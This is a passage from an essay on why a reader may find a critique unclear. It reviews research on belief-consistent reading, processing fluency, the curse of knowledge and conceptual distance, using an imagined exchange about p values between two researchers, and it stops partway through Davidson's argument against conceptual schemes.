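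Edwards and Smith leave open whether strong feelings are evidence of a motive. Their explanation requires only that people search for counterarguments, and they note that people might do this to be accurate or to protect their self-esteem. People who feel strongly may also be more certain, so wishes and prior beliefs could produce the same behavior here, as they could elsewhere. Repetition is harder to justify by prior belief, because saying the same thing twice adds no evidence. Edwards and Smith suggest that these students either wanted to make more objections than they had, or were too agitated to notice that they were repeating themselves.

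### Belief compared with quality

In three experiments reported in 2025, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann of University College London found that agreement with the conclusion affected people's ratings of an argument about three times as much as the argument's actual quality did. People even rated near-identical incoherent texts differently depending on the conclusion attached to them.

A follow-up study, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), analysed the answers of 112 Americans. Participants said how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated a 75-word argument for each claim on a six-point scale. Half the arguments were good, and the other half were inconsistent, meaning that they supported the claim, then gave evidence against it, then supported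 it again. Participants rated the good arguments 0.68 points higher than the inconsistent ones, but people who fully accepted a claim rated the argument for it 1.2 points higher than people who fully rejected it.

These numbers depend on the materials, and quality would presumably have counted for more if the bad arguments had been worse. Participants noticed quality whatever they believed, since the gap between good and inconsistent arguments was about the same among people who accepted the claim and those who rejected it. Deans-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that some influence of belief may be reasonable on Bayesian grounds.

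The follow-up mainly tested memory. Deans-Browne and colleagues suspected that an argument that fits a reader's beliefs calls up related knowledge, which the reader then mistakes for part of the argument. If so, people should be more likely to say they recognise sentences that fit their beliefs, whether or not they had read them. After the ratings, participants took a surprise test in which they judged whether they had seen each of a series of sentences. They could tell old sentences from new ones, but belief had no general effect on their answers. It made no measurable difference for good arguments. For inconsistent arguments, it raised people's confidence that they had seen sentences that fit their beliefs, whether or not they had, by at most a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

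These people remembered the arguments they rated poorly about as well as the ones they liked. If Ben gives Ana's argument a low rating, she can't conclude that he didn't understand it.

### Testing what a reader has understood

Someone may recognise a sentence without understanding it. Ben might remember that his p value "counts results that did not occur", yet be unable to work out that the same scores could have produced a different p value. He would then lack what psychologists call a situation model, a mental representation of what a text describes.

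Tobias Richter, a psychologist at the University of Würzburg, and his colleagues have spent years measuring how beliefs affect situation models. In a typical experiment, people read texts on both sides of a controversy and then judge a list of sentences. Some are paraphrases of the text. Others are inferences, which the text does not state but which a reader who has understood it will have drawn. The rest are distractors, which are on the topic but neither appear in the text nor follow from it. Maier and Richter (2015), in *Effects of Text-Belief Consistency and Reading Task on the Strategic Validation*, calculate the strength of the situation model as:

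score = z(share of inferences accepted) − z(share of distractors accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that one half becomes 0. A reader who accepts six of eight inferences and two of eight distractors scores 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35. A reader who accepts six of each scores 0, because he says yes often but cannot tell which statements follow from the text.

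In *Text-belief consistency effect in adolescents´ comprehension of multiple documents from the Web*, Abendroth and Richter found the text-belief consistency effect in 72 German high school pupils, aged 17 on average. Each pupil read four texts of about 900 words, on either vaccination or global warming, and took a comprehension test after each one. Pupils who read both texts on one side and then both on the other scored 2.07 on the texts they agreed with and 1.72 on those they disagreed with. Agreement accounted for 18 percent of the variation in scores that other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.18).

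On average, these pupils understood the opposing texts somewhat less well, but their score of 1.72 was well above zero, so they still understood a good deal. If Ben really can't see any objection in what Ana wrote, an effect of this size is unlikely to be the whole reason.

### Checking a text against beliefs

Abendroth and Richter explain the effect with the Two-step Model of Validation. In the first step, readers automatically check each new piece of text against whatever knowledge and beliefs are active in their minds, even if they have no wish to defend anything. When a statement fails the check, it briefly disrupts their reading. They usually then read on without adding it to their understanding of the issue, and save their effort for information that seems plausible.

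The second step is optional and takes effort. A reader who notices the conflict, cares about resolving it and knows enough to do so can look for reasons that might support the unwelcome statement, or compare it with what other texts say. This leads to a better understanding of the opposing side.

This can be reconciled with Edwards and Smith, whose students gave opposing arguments more attention. Those students had two sentences to read and an instruction to judge them, while Richter's readers had several pages and often no instruction to judge anything. A person can easily take the time to attack a two-sentence argument and still miss the details of a long opposing article.

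In *Cognitive processes underlying the text-belief consistency effect*, Maier, Richter and Britt (2018) tracked the eye movements of 41 psychology students as they read texts on the same two topics. Students with strong beliefs spent longer rereading words within a sentence when the text opposed their beliefs (about 65 milliseconds per word) than when they agreed with it (57 milliseconds). Students with weak beliefs showed no difference. This matches the stumble in the first step, although the statistical support was weak (p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction).

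How students reread the texts depended on the order in which the texts were presented. When students read both texts on one side and then both on the other, they were no more likely to return to an earlier sentence from a text that opposed their beliefs than to any other. When the sides alternated, they returned to opposing sentences more often than to sentences that supported their beliefs. They also spent longer rereading the reasons given for opposing claims than the reasons for claims that supported their beliefs.

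### Alternating the two sides

Alternating the texts also made readers' knowledge of the two sides more equal. In the eye-tracking study, Maier and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the texts' arguments for each side students included in an essay they wrote after reading. Abendroth and Richter used the situation-model scores described above.

| Measure | Order of texts | Side the reader agreed with | Opposing side |
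|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments in essay, 41 students | One side, then the other | 2.96 | 1.56 |
| Arguments in essay, 41 students | Alternating | 2.25 | 1.62 |
| Situation-model score, 72 pupils | One side, then the other | 2.07 | 1.72 |
| Situation-model score, 72 pupils | Alternating | 2.00 | 1.95 |

The gap shrank in both experiments, but in different ways. The pupils' scores on the opposing texts improved. The students' essays became more balanced mainly because they included fewer arguments for the students' own side, with hardly any more opposing arguments than before. The students' result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes alternation will help readers understand a critique.

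Changing the order of the texts doesn't change what readers believe or, presumably, want to be true, so if it can remove the effect, at least part of the effect comes from how people divide their attention. Maier and colleagues think that alternating the texts keeps both positions in readers' minds at once, so they notice the conflict and try to resolve it. In their study, the students who looked back the most wrote balanced essays after reading alternating texts, but those who looked back the least did not. A motive could still play some part, because it is easier to avoid thinking about a conflict when the two sides are presented far apart.

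The essays are also an imperfect test of understanding, because Maier and colleagues asked students to state and justify their own view as well as cite arguments against it, and people defending a view naturally give more arguments for it. The same students answered 24 comprehension questions after each text, and neither their beliefs nor the order of the texts made a significant difference to their answers. *Effects of Task Relevance Instructions and Topic Beliefs on Reading Processes* (Bohn-Gettler and McCrudden, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Richter's group in which people read one side at a time. These readers were better at identifying inferences from the texts they agreed with, but better at identifying paraphrases of the texts they disagreed with. They seem to have remembered the content of the opposing texts better but drawn fewer inferences from it.

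Both experiments in the table had too few participants who doubted vaccines or human-caused warming to analyse separately, so the researchers analysed only those who held the majority view. The "opposing" texts were therefore always the ones that called vaccination harmful or global warming natural. Students in pilot studies had rated the texts on the two sides as similarly understandable, but the texts may still have differed in ways that made one side harder to take in. Such differences can't easily explain why order mattered, but they could have inflated the overall gap.

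### Giving people a reason to attend

Maier and Richter's 2015 experiment avoids this problem because its 39 participants were almost evenly divided over whether radiation from mobile phones is a health risk. They had 35 minutes to read one text on each side, switching between the two as they liked and saying their thoughts aloud. Maier and Richter asked half of them to memorise as many facts as possible, and the other half to form a justified opinion.

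Participants who were memorising spent about 14 minutes on the text they agreed with and 11 on the opposing text. Those forming an opinion spent about 12 minutes on each. They also checked the opposing text more, for example by comparing its claims with their own knowledge or with the other text. Participants who checked the opposing text most tended to understand it better and the text they agreed with worse, perhaps because they had less effort to spare for the latter. This last analysis is tentative because it fitted a model with many paths to only 39 people. Maier and Richter also reminded participants of their task about every seven minutes, and the opinion group's reminders asked them to evaluate what they were reading.

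The memorisers could presumably have read the opposing text just as thoroughly, but they seem to have neglected it because their task gave them no particular reason to attend to it. This looks more like saving effort than being unable to follow the text, and a critic could fix it fairly easily. The result doesn't explain why people save effort on opposing texts in particular. They may expect to learn little from a source they think is wrong, or find it unpleasant to read.

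Bohn-Gettler and McCrudden gave students more specific instructions. The students read a text on whether science classes should teach intelligent design, the idea that life had an intelligent creator, and were told to focus on the arguments either for or against. In a first experiment, 88 students remembered the arguments they had been told to focus on better than the others, whether or not they agreed with them. In a second, 76 students thought aloud as they read. Whatever their instructions, they supported the arguments they agreed with and attacked the ones they didn't, but they again better remembered the arguments they had been told to focus on.

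These students remembered arguments even as they disputed them. Ben could likewise be learning Ana's critique thoroughly while he argues with every line of it, though someone watching might think he isn't listening.

### What prior knowledge does

Knowledge might make readers less biased against opposing arguments, because they need it to make sense of claims they find implausible. Jennifer Wiley reported evidence for this in 2005. Readers who knew little about a topic remembered more arguments for their own side than against it, while knowledgeable readers, some of them graduate students in law or political science, remembered both sides equally well.

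Abendroth and Richter found the opposite among their pupils. Those who did better on a test of basic facts scored 2.28 on the texts they agreed with and 1.93 on the others. Those who did worse scored 1.79 and 1.74, which is no real difference. Abendroth and Richter suggest that the less knowledgeable pupils struggled to understand any of the texts, so their beliefs had little comprehension to interfere with. The more knowledgeable pupils understood the texts and knew enough to notice a conflict with their beliefs, but they weren't experts and couldn't work through it. They had answered only about three quarters of some fairly elementary questions correctly.

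On this view, the effect is small among people who know very little, larger among people who know something, and small again among experts. This would reconcile the two results, but Abendroth and Richter proposed it after seeing their data, and their knowledge test was not very reliable. The proposal does suggest that conceptual distance and the text-belief consistency effect are different difficulties. A reader who lacks the concepts should do badly on texts from either side. If Ben also gets lost in a defence of p values written at the same technical level as Ana's critique, his beliefs are probably not the reason he finds her critique unclear.

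### When the text threatens a group

The evidence so far on how readers understand arguments could be explained by their beliefs and limited effort alone. In *For Me or for Them*, Maier, Richter and colleagues looked for a motive by studying readers with a social identity at stake. Their participants were psychology students at the University of Kassel, which is known for specialising in psychoanalysis. The students read that the government planned to reform psychotherapy training, and then read one text arguing that psychoanalysis is more effective than cognitive behavioural therapy and another arguing the reverse. The researchers measured which therapy each student favoured and how strongly they identified with the group "Kassel psychology students", and analysed the results of 42 people.

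Belief alone did not predict what the students understood. Maier and colleagues estimated scores for students with strong and weak identification:

| Identification with the group | Therapy the student favoured | Score on text for psychoanalysis | Score on text for cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Psychoanalysis | 2.14 | 1.60 |
| Strong | Cognitive behavioural therapy | 0.96 | 1.71 |
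| Weak | Psychoanalysis | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Weak | Cognitive behavioural therapy | 2.42 | 1.68 |

Students who identified strongly with the group understood the text they agreed with better, whether they favoured psychoanalysis or cognitive behavioural therapy. The standardised difference was fairly small in both cases (Cohen's d = 0.33). Among students who identified weakly, those who favoured psychoanalysis understood both texts about equally poorly. Those who favoured cognitive behavioural therapy understood the opposing text better than the one they agreed with (d = 0.45), perhaps because they were curious about the approach their university was known for.

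If readers only checked texts automatically against their beliefs, it would be hard to explain why attachment to a group makes such a difference, let alone reverses the effect. This is the best evidence among these experiments that what a reader cares about can affect his understanding of a text as well as his rating of it. It is also the closest to Ben's situation, since p values are customary in his profession.

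But this is one small study, and group loyalty alone doesn't explain its results. The students who identified strongly but favoured cognitive behavioural therapy did worst on the text that defended their own group's tradition. Maier and colleagues conclude that people protect their own beliefs before those of their group. However, they had said beforehand that such students might protect either one, so this result could hardly have contradicted their prediction. They also measured identification rather than assigning it, so stronger prior beliefs could produce the same pattern. Students who identify strongly with their department may have argued about therapy more often and hold firmer opinions. Finally, the scores in the table are estimates from a statistical model, not averages of four separate groups, which would have been very small.

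### From students to experts

These researchers studied students, school pupils and online volunteers, mostly on public controversies. None of them gave specialists a critique of the specialists' own work, and Richter's group took care to write texts that readers would find about equally easy. So applying the results to Ben takes some guesswork, and the guesses about how people rate arguments differ from the guesses about how well they understand them.

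Expertise probably doesn't stop people from marking down opposing arguments. Edwards and Smith's students showed this bias on the issues they said they knew more about. On all seven issues, students who claimed more knowledge also had stronger feelings. Someone who has used p values for fifteen years knows many replies to critics and can recall one quickly. Those replies may also be better than a student's, so an expert's low rating is more likely to be deserved.

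Wiley's results suggest that expertise helps people understand opposing arguments, at least in their own field. Ben's case is less clear because he is an expert in memory experiments, not statistical theory. Like Abendroth and Richter's better-informed pupils, he may know enough to see that Ana's conclusion conflicts with his practice but too little to work out why she might be right.

Why Ben reads the critique, and what he has read before it, may matter as much as what he knows. A referee assessing a critique has a task like that of Maier and Richter's opinion group, and should give it a fair share of attention. A researcher catching up on a comment thread is more like the memorisers. Ben has also read and written many papers that take p values for granted before coming to Ana's objection. This is similar to the pupils reading one side and then the other, which left them with a poorer understanding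 of the opposing side.

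## Processing fluency and the feeling that a text is unclear

When Ben says he cannot see the objection, he is partly reporting a feeling. Ana's sentence was hard to read, and he blames the sentence. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to take in a text or idea. This feeling affects a wide range of judgments. For example, people like things better, and are more likely to think statements true, when they find them easy to perceive (Wänke and Hansen, 2015, *Relative Processing Fluency*).

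People feel the difficulty directly but have to guess at its cause. Ben may be tired, he may not know a word, or Ana may have written badly. If he guesses wrong, he takes his own difficulty as a sign that her text is unclear or that what she says about p values is false. Such guesses are often reasonable, since people do tend to stumble over a statement that clashes with everything they know. But reading can also feel easy or hard for reasons unrelated to what a text says.

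### Repetition, colour and familiar words

One such reason is having seen a statement before. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes some of those statements with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the inflated results of small studies, they estimated an average difference of 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would outscore a comparable new one about 60 percent of the time. The effect varied a lot between studies, but it appeared even among people who knew the relevant facts or could earn money by being accurate.

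The colour of a statement's text can also affect whether people judge it true, even though colour is no evidence of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students called more of them true when the letters were blue or red, which are easy to read on white, than when they were green, yellow or light blue. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

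Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe an earlier experiment in which people without medical training read the same medical arguments either in everyday words or with many technical terms. Those who read the everyday versions agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgment more and felt less need to ask an expert.

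Most researchers explain the effect of repetition as misattribution, meaning that people mistake the ease of rereading for a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues also describe a newer explanation, the referential theory, which holds that repetition strengthens the links between concepts in a reader's memory. Both could be right. Under the referential theory, Ben may find Ana's sentence unconvincing because he has few links between its concepts, which is close to conceptual distance.

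Believing a statement can also make it feel easier to read. In five experiments with 712 participants, *Truth feels easy* found that people judged true statements easier to read than false ones, but only when they knew which were which. Belief can also affect comprehension. Abendroth and Richter (2021) produced the text-belief consistency effect in 54 students by first showing them a video for or against spider silk, and how plausible the students found each text accounted for the effect. So Ben may find Ana's sentence unclear partly because he thinks it is false, even if he doesn't want it to be.

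### Easy and difficult texts about climate change

Scharrer and colleagues tested whether easy wording still matters when readers already have an opinion. They selected 43 students who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change and were not studying a related science. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two attributed climate change to human activities, methane emissions in one and deforestation in the other. The other two attributed it to changes in the sun's activity or the earth's orbit. Every text had an easy version and a difficult one, which used many technical terms and abbreviations. Both versions stated the main claim in plain words, so students could always tell which position a text supported.

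The students gave these average ratings after reading, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Claim they believed, easy text | Claim they believed, difficult text | Claim they rejected, easy text | Claim they rejected, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in their own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
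| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Easy wording helped claims the students already believed, but made no reliable difference to claims they rejected. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that the students were reminded how little they knew when a claim clashed with their beliefs, so an easy text no longer made them confident.

The result for agreement is less secure than the others. The effect of wording did not differ clearly between the two kinds of claim (p = 0.066), and the students' ratings of the claims before reading already differed a little by chance. For claims they rejected, agreement rose by 0.53 points with the easy text and 0.07 with the difficult one, a gap of 0.46. For claims they believed, the gap was 0.56. These changes suggest that easy wording may have increased agreement with unwelcome claims almost as much as with welcome ones. The differences in credibility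 and confidence are statistically clearer, but the students gave those ratings only after reading, so they cannot be compared with earlier ones.

The students also wrote letters to an imaginary friend explaining their verdicts. When the text was difficult, 35 percent of those who believed the claim and 37 percent of those who rejected it gave the text's comprehensibility as a reason. When the text was easy, the figures were 14 and 7 percent. If these students had been calling texts unclear because they disliked the claims, many should have complained about easy texts whose claims they rejected, but only 7 percent did. However, they had much less at stake than Ben, since none of them had written a paper on the subject.

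### What a critic gains by rewriting

Suppose Ana tries again in everyday words: "Your 0.04 includes the chance of differences bigger than the one you got. If that chance changed, your p value would change, even with the same scores." She shouldn't expect this to win Ben over, and it might harden his opposition. Scharrer and colleagues discuss a 2017 study in which Goldberg and Carmichael described political policies in simple or complex language. With simple language, people thought better of policies that fitted their beliefs and worse of policies that didn't. Scharrer and colleagues point out that the simple wording may just have made it easier to see which policies fitted. If something similar happens to Ben, he will at least be rejecting what Ana means.

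Rewriting a text in familiar words also doesn't add missing steps to its argument. The easy climate texts contained the same arguments as the difficult ones. Ben may understand every word of Ana's new version and still not see why a p value shouldn't depend on bigger differences, because she hasn't given him the reason.

Ana also can't rely on readers who tell her the new version is clear. A colleague who already distrusts p values will probably find it easy and feel confident about it, even if he couldn't explain it.

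She could also repeat herself. PsyPost's *Repetition boosts belief in false climate claims even for climate science advocates* describes two experiments in which people who accept climate science found sceptical claims more believable if they had seen them before. Repetition could make her critique more believable to Ben too, but it would do just as much for a bad critique.

### Whether difficult print makes people think harder

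Some psychologists have proposed that a little difficulty helps readers by prompting them to think more carefully. Hernandez (2013), in *Disfluency disrupts the confirmation bias*, applied this idea to people who already had a view. In two studies with Jesse Preston, he found that people supported their own side less after reading counterarguments in a hard-to-read form. One study was about capital punishment, and according to a summary on Patrick Durusau's blog, liberals and conservatives who read the argument in an easy font ended up much further apart than those who read it in a difficult one. The other was a mock trial, in which the researchers first led some participants to view the defendant more favourably than others did.

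Hernandez concluded that the difficult font made people consider the opposing view more carefully. Those readers may instead have taken in less of the argument, and so had less to react to. Goldberg and Carmichael's participants also reacted less strongly when the language was complex, a result that can be explained without assuming they were thinking harder.

The wider evidence that hard-to-read print improves thinking has held up badly. In a 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues, 40 Princeton students solved three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Students who read the problems in a clear font solved 1.90 on average, and those who read them in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45.

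*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. Average scores were 1.43 with a clear font and 1.42 with a difficult one, although people took slightly longer with the difficult font, about 53 seconds rather than 50. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit, and all of it came from a problem about machines making widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students with the clear font had solved that problem, compared with half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, so the original clear-font group seems to have done unusually badly by chance.

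Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit either, whatever the participants' skill with numbers. Alter's group had also reported that hard-to-read fonts help people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Meyer and colleagues count one successful replication of this result and four failures, and Collins, in *The study that just won't die*, adds another failure from the large Many Labs 2 project. The evidence on memory is more mixed. Meyer and colleagues thought that on balance hard-to-read fonts helped people remember, but Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, found no such benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to aid memory.

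There is good evidence that repetition makes statements seem somewhat truer and that jargon makes lay readers less ready to agree, but little evidence that difficult print improves reasoning. None of these replications tested Hernandez's result, but they undermine his explanation of it. Ana has no reason to make her critique harder to read.

### Texts that really are unclear

Sometimes the reader is right that a text is unclear. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes academic writing that is not only obscure but impossible to make clear, which he calls unclarifiable unclarity. If someone produces a clear version of such a text, it is not recognisable as a version of what the text said. A text can have this flaw whatever the writer intended, so an honest person can write or repeat one in good faith.

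Cohen points out that a sentence can be unclear in itself, but a reader may also not see why someone said it, or why it should support something else. Ben could have any of these problems with Ana's remark, and rewording it might solve only the first.

Cohen suggests testing a text by adding or removing a "not". If the text seems just as plausible afterwards, it is unclear. The test is useful for impressive sentences that one reads quickly and half accepts, but its result depends on who applies it. Someone with no statistics may find "the evidence in a result depends on outcomes that did not occur" as plausible as the opposite, though statisticians have argued over these two claims for decades and know that they differ. A reader who lacks the concepts would therefore wrongly conclude from the test that a good text is unclear.

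Cohen also declined to define "clear", and accepted that people with different background beliefs may apply different standards, some of them wrongly. Prospect reports that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose account of bullshit Cohen was answering, thought this omission was fatal. It is at least a serious problem for Ben and Ana, because they disagree about whether Ana's remark is clear enough.

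Sperber (2010) argues in *The Guru Effect* that people often find a text profound when they don't understand it, if it comes from an intellectual authority. They trust the author, so they assume there is something to understand. People in a group can then reinforce each other's admiration. Technical language made authors seem less credible in the climate experiment, but those authors were strangers on the internet. An author's admirers might therefore see depth in a difficult paragraph that seems confused to everyone else.

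Writers can fool themselves in the same way. Cohen quotes Michael Otsuka's suggestion that many academics aim at profundity and end up obscure. Even they can see that a thought is ordinary when they write it clearly, but unclear writing makes it hard for anyone to show that the thought isn't profound.

### A sound idea in a clumsy form

Early calculus is a hard case for both Cohen and Sperber. To find how fast x² changes, Newton and his followers let x grow by a tiny amount, o. The square then grows by (x + o)² − x², which equals 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives 2x + o. They dropped the o, which left 2x, the right answer. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that they could not treat o as something when they divided by it and as nothing when they dropped it. He was right that the reasoning was unclear. Mathematicians cleared it up in the nineteenth century with the idea of a limit.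 If o is small enough, 2x + o comes as close to 2x as anyone likes, so o never has to be zero.

The early calculus was clarifiable by Cohen's definition, because people eventually clarified it. But nobody could have known in 1734 that they would. Berkeley could say only that no one had yet made sense of the method, which would also have been true if the method had been nonsense. It is also debatable whether limits are a version of what Newton meant or replace it. Abraham Robinson gave a different rigorous account in the 1960s, using infinitely small numbers.

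Adding "not" is a better test here, at least for the results, which were clear and correct even though the reasons for them were obscure. Anyone could check the claim that x² changes at a rate of 2x. When x goes from 3 to 3.001, x² rises by 0.006001, which is 6.001 times the change in x, and nobody who did the calculation would find "not about 6" as plausible as "about 6".

An admirer who accepted the method because Newton was a genius would have behaved just like a guru's disciple. His trust would have been well placed, but he could not have known this from how deep the text seemed. He could have found out by using the method on new problems and checking the answers without asking Newton.

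Most critiques don't include sums to check, so a good objection stated clumsily can be hard to tell from an empty one. Demands for clarity can also put inarticulate people at a disadvantage. In a comment on the eschwitz newsletter, a reader called Kaplan describes someone more sophisticated picking on him for being vague and obscure. If Ana has noticed a real problem but cannot yet explain it well, Ben may be right that her remark is unclear but still wrong to dismiss it.

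### What the feeling is evidence of

An invented example shows how much Ben can learn from finding a critique unclear. Suppose he reads equal numbers of four kinds of critique: badly written ones, which seem unclear to him 80 percent of the time; ones that use a concept he lacks, which also seem unclear 80 percent of the time; ones with a conclusion he doesn't want, which seem unclear 60 percent of the time; and ones with none of these problems, which seem unclear 10 percent of the time. Of the critiques that seem unclear, about 35 percent will be badly written, 35 percent will use a concept he lacks, 26 percent will have a conclusion he doesn't want, and 4 percent will have none of these problems.

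He can therefore be fairly sure that something is wrong, but he has learned little about what it is. Reading the sentence again won't help much if it seems unclear each time for the same reason. The strength of the feeling isn't a good guide either, since jargon, missing knowledge and disbelief can all make reading harder. Ana's feeling that the sentence is perfectly clear is no better as evidence, because of the curse of knowledge.

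## Conceptual distance between frameworks

Ben may find Ana's remark hard to follow because he is missing a step between what she said and what she concludes. Or he may lack a concept she relies on, attach a different concept to a word they both use, or not know what she counts as a good reason. These are all forms of conceptual distance, but they need different remedies.

### Missing steps

An argument can be hard to follow even when its words are familiar. London has more people with hair than any human head has hairs, so at least two Londoners with hair have exactly the same number of hairs. Some people understand both halves of this but don't see why the second follows. They need to picture numbered rooms, one for each possible number of hairs, with each of these Londoners sent to the room that matches their hair count. There are more people than rooms, so at least two people have to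 share. Most see the point at once, without learning any new vocabulary.

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "inferential distance" for the number of steps between what an audience already accepts and what a speaker wants it to accept. He thinks people underestimate this distance, so speakers go back one step in their explanations when they need to go back two or more. The audience then hears a claim with no visible support and decides the speaker is a fool, while the speaker, who finds the claim obvious, decides the audience is stupid or obstinate.

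Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people who shared all their background knowledge, so a speaker rarely had to explain more than one new concept. He offers no test of this speculation, and the mistake he describes could be just as common if people simply find it hard to set aside what they know.

Speakers leave out steps even when they are being careful. Ballantyne, whose four clarity conditions describe Ana's position, borrows the term "argument sketch" from the philosopher John Pollock. A sketch gives some of an argument's premises and inferences and relies on the audience to supply the rest. People could hardly talk without sketches, because a complete argument would be too long to listen to. Ana's sketch was a single sentence, that Ben's p value depends on data he never observed. Written out, her argument might go like this:

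1. The p value includes the probability of results that Ben did not get.
2. Which other results he could have got depends on his plan for collecting data.
3. So two experimenters with the same data and different plans can get different p values.
4. The plan tells us nothing about whether the technique works.
5. A measure of evidence shouldn't change with something that tells us nothing about the hypothesis.
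6. So the p value is a poor measure of evidence.

Suppose a reader has an 80 percent chance of supplying each of the first five lines, independently of the others. He will supply all five only about a third of the time. If Ana puts the chance at 95 percent per line, she will expect him to succeed about 77 percent of the time. These invented figures show how a small error about each step becomes a large one about the whole argument.

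### How badly speakers judge what gets across

Psychologists attribute errors like Ana's to the curse of knowledge. *Having the Courage to Explain Research in Plain Language* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2023) describes the best-known demonstration, by Elizabeth Newton. People tapped out 120 songs and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only three. The tappers presumably heard the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks.

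*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, by Lau, Geipel and colleagues, reports a more recent experiment with 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, most of them in Beijing. Each pair sat back to back and, in each of twelve rounds, saw an ambiguous phrase with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could express suspicion of an affair, suspicion of a planned surprise, anger at lateness or ordinary curiosity. The researchers randomly picked one meaning for the speaker to convey by saying the phrase. The listener chose one of the four meanings, and then both people said whether they thought the choice was correct. Both had an incentive to communicate successfully.

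Speakers thought their listeners had understood them 70 percent of the time. Listeners had actually understood 44 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Listeners overestimated even more, believing they had understood 85 percent of the time. In 61 percent of rounds, both people thought they had succeeded, and in about half of those they were wrong. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

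Lau and colleagues then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese but had the phrases and meanings in English. The Americans chose correctly 35 percent of the time but thought they had done so 65 percent of the time. The Chinese speakers knew that these listeners would not know the language, yet still predicted that they would choose correctly 50 percent of the time.

The curse of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the listeners didn't know the intended meaning and overestimated more than the speakers did. In an earlier experiment, people who knew the meaning and overheard the speaker did not overestimate as much as the speaker, although they had the same knowledge. The task also tested tone of voice rather than reasoning, and nobody could ask questions, so it resembles a comment thread more than a conversation and may exaggerate how badly Ana and Ben would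 do face to face. *The "Curse of Knowledge" When Predicting Others' Knowledge* is closer to the problem of missing background. In its four experiments, participants studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers, and their own knowledge distorted their estimates.

A critic who overestimates what a reader knows may come to suspect the reader's motives. Beattie and Beattie (2023), in *Political polarization*, reason that if I assume you have all my facts and you still disagree, I will conclude that you are biased, lazy or bad. They found that partisans in Hong Kong and the United States overestimated how many opponents had heard of stories from news outlets on the partisans' own side. The evidence that this overestimate leads people to judge opponents more harshly is mixed. Telling people that a particular opponent did not know their facts made no difference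 to how they judged him. But when people rated informed and uninformed opponents side by side, they rated the uninformed more kindly, and their ratings of opponents in general were closer to those they gave the informed, as one would expect if they normally assumed that opponents knew the same facts they did.

### When a word has a second meaning

Adding steps to an explanation does not help a reader who attaches the wrong concept to a word. In 1947 Thomas Kuhn, then a graduate student in physics, read Aristotle on motion and found him absurd. He couldn't understand how such a good observer of animals and politics had written such nonsense. Then he realised that the word translated as "motion" covered change in general, including an acorn's growth into an oak and a patient's recovery. A falling stone was another example of a thing changing its state. Much of what had looked like bad physics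 now made sense to Kuhn, though he still did not think it was true.

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution hold "incommensurable" theories. They disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them, and some of the words they share have changed meaning. Ptolemy's followers called any body that wanders among the fixed stars a planet, which included the sun and moon but not the earth. Copernicus's followers used the word for bodies that circle the sun. They could therefore regard "the earth is a planet" as a discovery, even though it was close to a contradiction in terms for Ptolemy's followers.

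The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. A square's side and diagonal are incommensurable because no unit, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. We can still compare their lengths as precisely as we like. Kuhn later stressed this point in response to readers who thought he meant that people could not compare rival theories at all.

A shared vocabulary may even hide the problem. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish*, gave Italians a task like the one in Beijing, with recordings in Spanish or in a Chinese dialect. Listeners also got a translation of each sentence, so they only had to judge what the speaker meant by it. With Spanish, the Italians were right 40 percent of the time but thought they were right 80 percent of the time. With the Chinese dialect, they were right 26 percent of the time but thought they were right 54 percent. They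 understood the speakers better in Spanish, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Native Mandarin speakers were likewise more overconfident about the dialect than about Spanish. Nobody has shown that technical words such as "evidence" have the same effect. If they do, Ana and Ben would notice their difficulty sooner had Ana used a word that Ben had never seen.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

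If concepts can differ this much, perhaps some readers could never understand some critiques. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea behind this worry makes no sense. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People with a different conceptual scheme would have to speak a language that we can't translate. If we can translate it, they share our scheme.
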